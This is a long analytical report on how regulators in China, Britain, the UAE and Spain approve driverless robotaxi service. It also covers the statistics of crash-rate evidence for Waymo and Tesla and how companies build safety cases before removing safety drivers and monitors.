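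In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu sell rides in cars with no employee aboard, while Beijing still required one in the front passenger seat. Baidu may have trusted its software more on some cities' roads than on others, but the law would have kept monitors in its Beijing cars regardless.

The permitted areas have since grown well beyond 60 square kilometres. In 2025 Shenzhen gave Pony.ai its first permit for driverless commercial rides across the whole city, according to Deng and He.

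Beijing still requires companies to appoint a safety monitor once there is no safety operator in the car. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the city's regulations penalise companies that fail to appoint qualified "safety operators or platform safety monitors". Platform monitors work from a control centre, so the last stage moves the job there from the car.

### The Wuhan stoppage and the permit freeze

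On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped at about the same time in Wuhan's streets. Some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside. Some could not open the doors, and others did not dare to step out into heavy traffic. This account comes from *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), a post on a website of curiosities, though it draws on a statement by the city's traffic police. Nobody had publicly explained the cause when the post appeared nine days later.

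An employee in each car could probably have let the passengers out and, if the manual controls still worked, driven the car to the kerb. Officials would have had little warning of the problem from a small staged trial, because with ten cars per company the same fault would have blocked at most ten lanes, which a city could have cleared quickly. The danger came from the size of the fleet and whatever the cars had in common, and neither depends on how well a single car drives.

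China then stopped issuing robotaxi authorisations for several months. It had resumed by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) describes the return as gradual and reports that Momenta, another Chinese developer, soon received a licence to test in Shenzhen. The freeze did not necessarily stop services that already had permits.

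At the end of 2026, a Chinese city may again authorise paid rides with no safety operator aboard, but a company needs separate permission in each city. The halt showed that a failure by one company in one city can delay its competitors elsewhere. By contrast, California's action against Cruise in 2023 did not suspend Waymo's permits.

### Why Wayve's London cars have drivers

Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. Every car has a safety driver, and a photograph in the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with hands ready to intervene.

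Transport for London (TfL) had licensed the cars in August as private hire vehicles, the British category for minicabs, as Ingham (2026) reported in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*. The licence requires a licensed driver to sit in the driver's seat and stay ready to intervene. Like Tesla in the Bay Area, Uber and Wayve have been able to charge fares from the first day but cannot remove the driver.

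Uber and Wayve chose to launch their London robotaxi service under a private hire licence, which requires a driver, when they could have waited for a driverless permit. That choice does not show whether Wayve's software could have driven alone, so *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) goes too far in calling the reason for the drivers "legal rather than technical".

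### The British permit for a car without a safety driver

Britain's approval route for driverless services opened on 15 May 2026, when part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* came into force. To carry passengers without a safety driver, a company needs three approvals in addition to the usual vehicle approval and registration.

| Approval | Who grants it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle special order | The Vehicle Certification Agency, for the transport secretary | Exempts the car from rules it cannot meet and attaches safety conditions |
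| Listing as self-driving | The transport secretary, under a 2018 Act | Recognises that the car can drive itself safely and lawfully |
| Passenger permit | The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), with local consent | Replaces taxi, private hire or bus licensing |

One of the rules that a driverless car cannot meet is a 1986 regulation against leaving a motor vehicle unattended.

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires applicants to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Officials audit the company's processes and assess its safety case, then check the evidence with spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. They also visit the operations centre to see whether staff follow the procedures in the application. The department sets no minimum number of test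 miles.

Britain's pilot scheme rejects an application at the outset if the car needs a safety driver, whether to control it or to watch it and step in. If Tesla had tried to bring its monitored Austin service to Britain, it would have had to tell officials whether the cars depended on the monitor. If they did, the service would have been ineligible for the scheme, and a private hire licence would have required the monitor to sit behind the wheel. Britain therefore has no equivalent of Beijing's passenger-seat stage. A company can keep an attendant aboard to help passengers, but only if the car can drive safely without one.

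Remote staff may only advise the car. Tesla's remote operators in Austin would not fit this rule because they sometimes drove stuck cars. Vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls, such as Zoox's vehicle and the Cybercab, are also unlikely to get approval for now because the approval rules do not yet allow for such designs.

Britain's first passenger permits will last about 12 to 18 months and later ones up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. The government can revoke the vehicle order if a company breaks the order's conditions, which may include giving notice before certain software changes.

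Permit holders must report collisions within 24 hours, along with dangerous occurrences that hurt nobody but could reasonably have led to a crash. American crash reports leave out those near misses. With nobody aboard, companies will depend on the car's sensors and on complaints to recognise the near misses they have to report.

This is an interim scheme. The government plans to bring the rest of the 2024 Act into effect in late 2027. Cars will then need authorisation under that Act instead of a listing under the 2018 Act, and companies running cars with nobody in charge on board will also need an operator's licence. The passenger permits will continue alongside both.

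### London's veto

A taxi-like service can get a permit only if the local taxi licensing authority (TfL in London) agrees. DVSA must also consult the police, other emergency services and traffic authorities that the service would substantially affect. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from the transport department, defends this division of labour, in which a national agency applies the same safety standards everywhere and local authorities judge the effect on their streets.

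The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that TfL should have the licensing power. The committee only advises, but its concerns indicate what TfL might ask about. It was not convinced that American safety results would carry over to London's complex roads, and it had heard no convincing plan for a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill. It also noted that the cars then on trial could not take wheelchairs. A driver can help an older passenger to the door or call an ambulance, so a city might want someone aboard even after it accepts that the software drives well.

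In October, TfL had not published its guidance on consent or said when it would, so companies could not yet design their applications around what TfL wanted. Over the summer, the trade body techUK had predicted that driverless passenger services would reach London in 2026 if TfL approved the applications then under consideration. But in early September, Popa found that no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

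This also applies to Waymo, which had announced plans to carry passengers in London. The committee reported in October that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet opened in Europe. Without the driverless approvals, Waymo could test its software on London's roads only under the government's code of practice for trials, which requires a safety driver who is ready, able and willing to take control. The code is not law, but Connick presents that requirement as a legal one too.

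### WeRide's year with operators in Abu Dhabi

WeRide, a Chinese developer, received a national licence from the United Arab Emirates in July 2023 to test and operate self-driving vehicles on public roads. In December 2024 its cars joined the Uber app in Abu Dhabi, with a safety operator in each. WeRide received a permit to sell rides without a safety operator at the end of October 2025, and it and Uber began selling them in late November.

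Uber's customers could first book the cars in 2024, but safety operators stayed in them for nearly another year, about as long as Beijing took to go from an empty driver's seat to an empty car. Deng and He are therefore too early in dating the fully driverless service to 2024. They put the fleet at more than 100 cars by the end of 2025.

These dates give the order of the permits but not the standard WeRide had to meet. Gasgoo reported that Baidu and its local partner AutoGo were also expanding a fully driverless fleet in Abu Dhabi that November, so the authorities were not making an exception for WeRide.

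Despite WeRide's driverless record, the company and Uber began with 20 supervised vehicles in Madrid after receiving Spain's first permit for Level 4 cars in September 2026, as Popa (2026) reported in *WeRide and Uber get Spain's first Level 4 driving permit*. They hope to open a commercial service by the end of the year, according to Monika (2026) in *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*. Streets, signs and driving habits differ enough between Abu Dhabi and Madrid that a careful company might start with supervised vehicles even if Spain did not require it.

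### Evidence before the change and liability after it

Beijing relied on a company's record of carrying passengers with staff aboard. That record comes from real streets, but the staff may have prevented crashes that the software would have had on its own. Britain's assessors examine the software and the company directly, and could in theory approve a car that has never carried a British passenger. To do this well, they must be able to find the gaps in a safety case written by people who know the system far better than they do.

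Removing the safety driver also changes who is legally responsible for a crash. In Wayve's London cars, the safety driver remains responsible even while the software is driving, and could be prosecuted over a mistake that the software began.

In a British pilot without a safety driver, the 2018 Act makes the insurer liable to people injured when the car causes a crash while driving itself. Injured people do not first have to prove what was wrong with the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the developer. The operator must have a policy that covers this before its cars go on the road. The permit holder remains responsible for the passenger service even if it hires another company to run part of it.

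Shenzhen's 2022 regulations divide liability in a similar way. If a car at fault in a crash has a driver, the driver is liable. Otherwise, the owner or manager is liable and can seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

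## How many miles it takes to show that a robotaxi is safe

California requires a company to test its cars for 50,000 miles without a driver before it can apply to sell driverless rides. Even if the cars finish that distance without a crash, their true crash rate could be as high as one every 16,700 miles. The same calculation works for any mileage claim a robotaxi company makes.

### What a crash-free record rules out

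Suppose that a fleet has a constant average rate of λ crashes per mile, and that one crash doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance of driving m miles without a crash is then e^(−λm), which shrinks as the rate rises. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it leaves open is the one that solves

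e^(−λm) = 0.05

which gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / m ≈ 3 / m

Three divided by 50,000 miles is one crash per 16,700 miles.

The cars may be much better than that, but 50,000 miles is too short to tell. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that human drivers on surface streets around four robotaxi cities were in a police-reported crash about once every 246,000 miles. A fleet that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance of completing California's 50,000 miles without a crash. A fleet would need to drive about 740,000 miles without a crash to show that it was at least as good as those drivers.

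That human rate is about twice the usual figure of one crash per 500,000 miles, partly because the usual figure includes a two-car crash only once, although it involved two drivers. Waymo puts the national rates at 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company's rate is based on its own crashed vehicles, so the fair comparison is with the human rate for crashed vehicles. Critics who compared Tesla's monitored fleet with one crash per 500,000 miles appear to have used the rate for crashes instead, which would overstate the gap by a factor of nearly 1.8.

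In July 2026 Tesla reported 380,000 miles without monitors and "zero notable incidents". If that meant no crashes at all, it would rule out crash rates worse than one per 127,000 miles. Live in the Future's *Tesla's Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* put the chance of a human driver matching that record at about 35%, which is correct if humans crash once per 360,000 miles. At the human crash rate that Teoh and colleagues give for Austin, the chance is 27%. Either way, a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that the robotaxis drive better than humans.

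If the fleet has had k crashes, the upper bound is the λ that solves

e^(−λm) × [1 + λm + (λm)²/2! + … + (λm)^k/k!] = 0.05

The left side is the chance of k crashes or fewer. The 3 in the simple formula becomes 4.74 after one crash, 6.30 after two and 16.96 after ten.

Deaths are so rare that comparing death rates takes far more driving. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death would raise the distance to 435 million miles.

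The formula assumes a constant rate, but companies keep changing their software, and miles driven before an update are only indirect evidence about the cars after it. It also assumes that crashes are independent, but cars that run the same software share its faults, as the stoppage in Wuhan showed. The bound applies only to the kind of driving the fleet did. A company that keeps its cars off difficult roads will get a lower rate even if its software is no better.

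### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has by far the largest driverless record. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including those that hurt people outside its car, and estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77. Over the full mileage, that is roughly 180 injury crashes instead of more than 1,000, or 82% fewer. By the same comparison, its cars also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 instead of 58.

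Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same areas, excluding freeways. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human count to include them. Human crash rates also vary within a city, so Waymo weights the rate in each area by how much its own cars drive there.

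Removing the first adjustment would lower the human rate to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to 74%, so the result doesn't depend on it. Waymo chose the method, but it publishes the list of crashes, the mileage and the location data, so anyone can redo the calculation. With about 180 injury crashes, chance alone could move Waymo's rate by only about 15% either way, so any large error would have to come from the human benchmark.

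Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up nearly half of its total. Other drivers probably caused most of the rear-end crashes, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead.

### The insurance institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger do research for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. To account for differences in reporting, they removed from the robotaxi count the scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, whereas Waymo added unreported crashes to the human count.

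The three researchers started with 977 incidents that companies testing or running Level 4 cars had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They dropped about a quarter, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving or there was no real crash. For each of the other 736, they read the description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Two of the three had to agree, or all three settled the case by discussion. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which makes the robotaxis look less safe.

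Only Waymo had published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Its driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on the judgment about what to count. The study's own numbers give these alternatives:

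| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with police-reported human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the researchers thought clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |
| Clearly or possibly reportable (the study's choice) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| All driverless crashes in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |

The last row compares every reported scrape with police-recorded crashes, which reverses the result. The ninefold figure for Tesla's monitored fleet comes from the same mistake.

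Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

San Francisco shows more clearly how much the result depends on the benchmark. The institute compared Waymo, which mostly drove in the city, with people driving anywhere in an urban area that includes Oakland. It puts the human injury-crash rate there at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo, which weights the human rate towards the streets its cars use, puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this fivefold difference. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than the institute's benchmark and 90% fewer than Waymo's own, but a fleet with a smaller advantage could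 look safer or more dangerous than human drivers depending on where the researcher drew the boundary of the comparison area.

The two analyses agree even though they use different assumptions about unreported crashes, which is reassuring. But both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so they are not fully independent.

### Objections to the comparisons

In February 2026, before the institute's study, Fortune quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as writing that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one. The two analyses compare similar places and types of road, but not equivalent trips, because neither could adjust for the time of day, which the human mileage data don't include. This may well put Waymo at a disadvantage in the comparison. In the institute's study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the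 dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. That would fit a fleet that drives more at night, when people crash more often.

Analysts raise a related objection, according to Quartz (2026), that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. This limits where the results apply. Both analyses exclude freeways, so neither is evidence that Waymo should get its California freeway rides back. IIHS president David Harkey also qualified the finding, saying in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer "on a limited scale".

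Streetsblog USA (2026) argued that the human driver is "way too low" a bar. Average human driving includes drunk, distracted and aggressive driving, and Teoh and colleagues agree that doing better than this average does not make a robotaxi service "safe". Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring the effect its cars have on the road, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a tougher comparison based on insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment.

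Some of the reduction in injuries has nothing to do with driving, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's sample had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This is a good response, and the institute's count of all reportable crashes also supports it.

Waymo's figures also pool many versions of its software. More than four-fifths of the miles were driven in 2025 or later, so the average mainly reflects recent versions, but it could hide a fault in the newest one.

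Neither analysis can establish that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. The cars in the institute's study had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of having none. Waymo gives no separate fatality rate because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Even if none of its crashes were fatal, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. For now, it cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results are encouraging, but they depend on the company's own model of events.

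Crash statistics also leave out harm that involves no collision. A copy of a Verge article, hosted on thevergetoday.pages.dev, describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Companies rarely have to report such delays to NHTSA.

Waymo's record is also weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged clearly or possibly reportable. They didn't calculate a rate because they lacked suitable mileage data. But if Cruise's five million or so miles were all driverless, it had about eight such crashes per million miles, more than six times Waymo's rate. Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco and Waymo mostly in Phoenix, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

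### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla's driverless mileage has grown quickly since the July announcement. The company announced one million miles on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By the end of that month, the total was close to two million miles (3.2 million kilometres), according to 苏 (2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*).

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this figure might include supervised driving. Tesla had already driven some 2.1 million paid miles with an employee aboard by July, according to figures in The Standard. But the 10 million miles might all be driverless, because the driverless total doubled in September and would have reached about 10 million by December at the same pace. Since the December figure is ambiguous, the September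 driverless total is safer to compare with crash reports.

Crash counts differ by source. In April, Ashok Elluswamy said that Tesla's unsupervised fleet had had "zero incidents", according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). By July he was saying that it had had "zero notable incidents" and that any reports involved other vehicles hitting stationary Teslas, according to Smart Cities Dive.

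*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted the driverless crashes in the company's reports to NHTSA. It found none before May, which supports the April statement, then three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September.

That makes 24 crashes in about two million miles, or one per 83,000 miles. For 24 crashes, the multiplier in the formula is 33.8, so the record rules out rates worse than one per 59,000 miles. This bound is weaker than the one Tesla's July claim seemed to support, even though Tesla's actual reports cover five times the mileage.

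The fleet had more crashes per month in August and September, which Motorhead describes as a surge, but its mileage rose faster than its crash count. Through July it had nine crashes in a little over 380,000 miles, roughly one per 45,000. In the next two months it had 15 in about 1.5 million miles, or one per 100,000. The counts are small, but they are better evidence of improvement, or of easier driving, than of decline.

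Motorhead's headline says the robotaxis are less safe than humans, but these reports can't establish that unless someone sorts the crashes as the institute did. If more than about eight of the 24 crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report, Tesla's rate was worse than the institute's human average. If the share was 17%, as it was for Waymo's driverless crashes, only about four were that serious, and Tesla's rate was half the human average. The true share is probably higher than Waymo's, because since June 2025 NHTSA has not required companies to report the most trivial damage.

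Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 crashes of any severity per million miles in the institute's sample. Tesla's had 12, even though they were counted under a rule that requires fewer reports. The difference is probably real, although the two fleets drove in different years and mostly in different cities.

Tesla's record looks better on injury crashes. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that injured someone. Over two million miles, human drivers would have had about 6.5 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark for Austin, and about 2.8 by the institute's. If Tesla had only one, the difference is statistically significant against Waymo's benchmark but not against the institute's. The institute's benchmark seems the better match, because Waymo weighted its own towards the streets its cars use, while Tesla's service, according to The Standard, often kept to outlying areas.

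Headline crash counts can also mix testing with passenger service. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reported eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Only four happened during driverless robotaxi service, all at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that caused injuries happened in higher-speed tests with a driver aboard.

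### Whether ten billion supervised miles can stand in

Tesla has far more miles from customers who supervise the software in their own cars. In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of training data. In April Elluswamy expected the customer fleet to reach that total within weeks, and Tesla North presented the mileage as an immense advantage.

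The larger mileage does help engineers find rare situations. Something that happens once in 100 million miles should turn up about 100 times in 10 billion miles, while two million driverless miles have only a 2% chance of including it even once. If Tesla's cars record such cases, its engineers can train the software on them and check whether the next version handles them.

Ten billion supervised miles would measure the crash rate of software and driver together almost exactly, but not how safely the software drives alone. As with Tesla's monitored robotaxis, that crash rate would not show what share of dangerous failures the humans caught, and more supervised miles would not help.

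The customer miles also differ from robotaxi miles. According to Motorhead, only 42% of the miles in Tesla's October safety report were off the highway, up from 36% a year earlier. An average across all roads therefore makes a service that works mainly in cities look safer than it is, though the city miles would still number in the billions. Customers can also switch the software off where they don't trust it, and Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of it.

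The supervised record also includes deaths. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found federal records of three more fatal crashes in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was reportedly engaged. Redactions in the records make it hard for outsiders to tell what part the software played.

Supervised miles could become much better evidence if Tesla replayed a random sample of its customers' takeovers in simulation, the method Waymo used for its Phoenix test drives.

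Musk's 10 billion miles was a target for training data, and reaching it would not by itself show that the cars were safe. Tesla began carrying passengers without monitors in January, months before the customer fleet was due to reach that total, so it did not treat the target as a precondition for removing them.

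## How Waymo and Tesla decided to take the person out

A company has to decide whether to remove its safety drivers before it has the driverless miles that could show whether the decision was right. Its evidence is limited to its own test results and supervised miles, in which staff may have prevented crashes. The company uses a safety case to argue from this evidence how the cars will drive alone.

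### What the standards ask for

Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, a developer must make a safety case for a particular use in a particular environment and get an assessment from someone independent of the development team. The standard doesn't set road tests that every car must pass or a maximum crash rate.

ISO/TS 5083, an international technical specification, covers the design and testing of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), written when the specification was still a draft, explained that it calls for developers to state acceptance criteria and validation targets. An acceptance criterion is the condition under which the remaining risk counts as reasonable, for example that the cars injure no more people per mile than human drivers do. A validation target is the figure a developer must reach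 to argue that it has met the criterion.

Both documents let the developer set its own numerical targets. A company could follow both and still set the targets too low, so anyone assessing a safety case has to check the reasons for the targets as well as the results.

Waymo tests its software in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, according to Schwall and colleagues. In simulation, engineers can repeat a rare conflict thousands of times, but the result depends on how well they have modelled the sensors and other road users. On a closed course, they can send a real car towards a dummy pedestrian, but they can only test situations they have thought of. On public roads, the car also meets situations they did not anticipate, with a safety driver aboard to deal with them. Engineers can then replay the driver's interventions in simulation.

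An outside auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures and whether its evidence supports its argument, but an auditor who runs no tests depends on the company's data. British officials make both checks before they approve a driverless pilot, and they also run their own spot tests.

### One claim, from hazard to release

If another driver runs a red light in front of a Waymo, the hazard is that the software brakes or steers too late. Waymo described its test for this kind of conflict in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), and Favarò and colleagues used it to show how the company builds a claim.

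The acceptance criterion is that, across each group of similar conflicts, the software does at least as well as a computer model of an unimpaired human driver who is looking at the hazard. The safety case then has to support the claims that this criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the software meets it.

Waymo has a good argument for the first statement. The model driver is never drunk or looking at a phone, so it is harder to outperform than the average human driver, which critics of Waymo's crash statistics consider too low a standard. But Waymo built the model itself, so an auditor would want to know whether it reacts as quickly as attentive people do.

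For the second statement, Waymo runs the software and the model driver through the same simulated conflicts and compares how often they crash and how badly people would be hurt. In a hypothetical set of 200 red-light conflicts, the software might avoid 12 crashes that the model driver has, but have 5 that the model driver avoids. Counting only crashes, the software would have 7 fewer and would pass if Waymo required it to have no more than the model driver.

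The five lost cases still matter because they might all involve the same situation, such as a truck hidden behind a bus. Waymo relies on other methods to catch problems in individual events. Its safety case template also has columns for the limits of each argument and the alternatives rejected, to discourage engineers from collecting only favourable evidence. One limit of this test is that it covers only conflicts that other people start, so it provides no evidence about whether a Waymo will run a red light itself.

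The employee responsible for the test reports the result to a steering committee of senior managers, which weighs it with the other results and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board makes the decision. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues wrote that missing a target would delay approval. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser rule, under which a single failing measure seldom decides the outcome, although a single event has sometimes blocked a release.

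### The rest of Waymo's review

Collision avoidance is one of twelve criteria in the 2025 paper, which fall into five rough groups.

| Subject | Waymo's criteria |
|---|---|
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted crash rate; traffic law; behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations that could cause severe injury |
| Getting stuck | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
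| Design | System safety; cybersecurity; checks that each requirement is met |
| Known faults | Investigation of bugs; tracking of risks that remain after a fix |
| Operation after launch | Monitoring, with the option of suspending all or part of the service |

Waymo predicts a crash rate by adding simulated crashes to real ones, much as it did for its Phoenix test drives. It rates each bug by the worst harm the bug could plausibly cause, so a bug that only made a car knock over a cone might still count as serious.

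The Safety Board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's total mileage or allow more miles in one city than in another. A mileage cap is useful when the crash rate is uncertain. If Waymo thought the rate of serious crashes could be as high as five per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles would keep the expected number of serious crashes at or below 0.5.

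The paper gives no targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo evaluates before it removes a driver but not what results it would accept. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators have to agree on what to measure before setting targets. Everyone in the approval process they describe works for Waymo, although the team that writes the safety case is separate from the team that runs the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias.

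Waymo's freeway record is a reason not to take the process on trust. Waymo wrote in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. But it returned to freeways in summer 2026 with changes that didn't keep its cars out of closed lanes, and it was still running driverless cars on freeways when California's DMV intervened in November.

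### Why Waymo starts each city with a driver

Waymo began testing in Phoenix without anyone at the wheel in late 2017. It opened a paid service there in December 2018, with safety drivers in the cars, and offered driverless rides to the general public in October 2020. That same month it published *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which treats removing the operator as a major change that requires the same review as new software or a larger operational design domain, with the operator staying if the review finds that the cars aren't ready.

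Waymo moved to driverless service faster in Miami than in Phoenix, where the public could ride with safety drivers for nearly two years before driverless rides became generally available. In Miami, Waymo tested with staff at the wheel in 2025, removed them in November and let employees ride first. Levin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* that public rides began on 22 January 2026. The public service never had safety drivers because Waymo had finished the supervised stage before it admitted passengers.

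Waymo still put people at the wheel in Miami, though by then it had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver. A safety case applies to a particular environment, and most of those miles came from Phoenix and California. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities that both fall within the software's permitted range of rainfall but get different amounts of rain. The software may be permitted to drive in downpours but have driven in far fewer of them than it will in Miami.

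Waymo's advantage over human drivers was also much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The human benchmarks explain some of that difference, but it is still a reason not to assume that a record will carry over from one city to another.

A short supervised stage cannot show that serious crashes are rare, but it can uncover common problems. If a local road layout caused the software to make a dangerous mistake once every 20,000 miles, there would be a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once in 60,000 miles of testing. The safety driver gives Waymo a chance to discover the problem without a crash.

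Waymo also has to prepare the rest of the service. Favarò and colleagues describe separate reviews of whether the company can support a release and handle incidents, neither of which depends on how well the software drives. For example, Waymo would need people in Miami to collect a car with a flat tyre even if the software drove perfectly there.

### Tesla's sequence in Austin

Tesla removed its Austin monitors while the public was already riding.

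| Date | Change in Austin |
|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | Service opens with a monitor in every car |
| December 2025 | Tests begin with nobody in the car |
| 22 January 2026 | First public rides without a monitor, in a few cars |
| Late April 2026 | Cars without monitors reach 25, the most so far |
| 3 June 2026 | Cars without monitors may serve the whole metropolitan area; about 20 are running |
| August 2026 | All 170 rides tracked over two weeks have no monitor |

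Tesla missed Elon Musk's end-of-2025 target for removing the safety monitors and spent December testing empty cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). When public rides without monitors began in January, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the company was mixing a few unmonitored cars into the monitored fleet and would raise the proportion over time. A rider's video from that day appears to show a Tesla company car following the taxi.

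Tesla also restricted where these cars could go. Before June they served only a small part of South Austin, and each expansion roughly doubled the area, according to Quartz (2026). Tesla added Dallas and Houston in April, but Dallas had only three cars and Houston six.

Starting with a few cars in a small area has the same effect as one of Waymo's mileage caps. If Tesla had misjudged the software, the cars could have done only limited damage before it found out. This was a sensible way to remove the monitors, regardless of how strong Tesla's evidence was when it began.

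### When the last monitors left

News reports make it seem that Tesla removed its Austin monitors three times. In January, Levin reported that Tesla had launched rides without a monitor. In June, Babu (2026), in *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin*, quoted Tesla's announcement that the unsupervised service now covered "the entire Austin Metro area". In August, The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* described the whole service as driverless.

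These reports are compatible, because the first such ride took place in January and such rides could go anywhere in the area from June. The dates don't show what share of the fleet ran without monitors. Austin officials counted roughly 50 Teslas in the city around the time of the June announcement, and Quartz put the number without monitors at about 20, so a customer booking that month could easily have got a car with a monitor.

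The August figure comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that mainly collects data from riders whose apps log their trips. Its creator, Ethan McKanna, told The Verge that all 170 Austin rides recorded over two weeks, in 54 cars, had no monitor. Cars the site had earlier listed as supervised were now running without a monitor. McKanna had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team, according to The Next Web.

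The 54 cars weren't a random sample, because the riders who log their trips may favour certain areas or hours. If they had been, the result would have been unlikely unless fewer than about 5% of the fleet still had monitors. Riders could have missed a few monitored cars, but the service can't still have been relying on monitors as much as it did in June.

How suddenly the change came is less clear. A week before McKanna's announcement, the tracker showed only 28 cars without monitors across six markets in Texas and Florida. By 23 August it showed more than 150 in Texas alone, according to *Unsupervised Tesla Robotaxis numbers in Texas spike ahead of the Cybercab launch* (Ro, 2026). McKanna attributed the jump to a change in how the site collected its data. Some of its earlier sources had been out of date, so the apparent decline in Tesla's fleet that summer may have been partly an error too.

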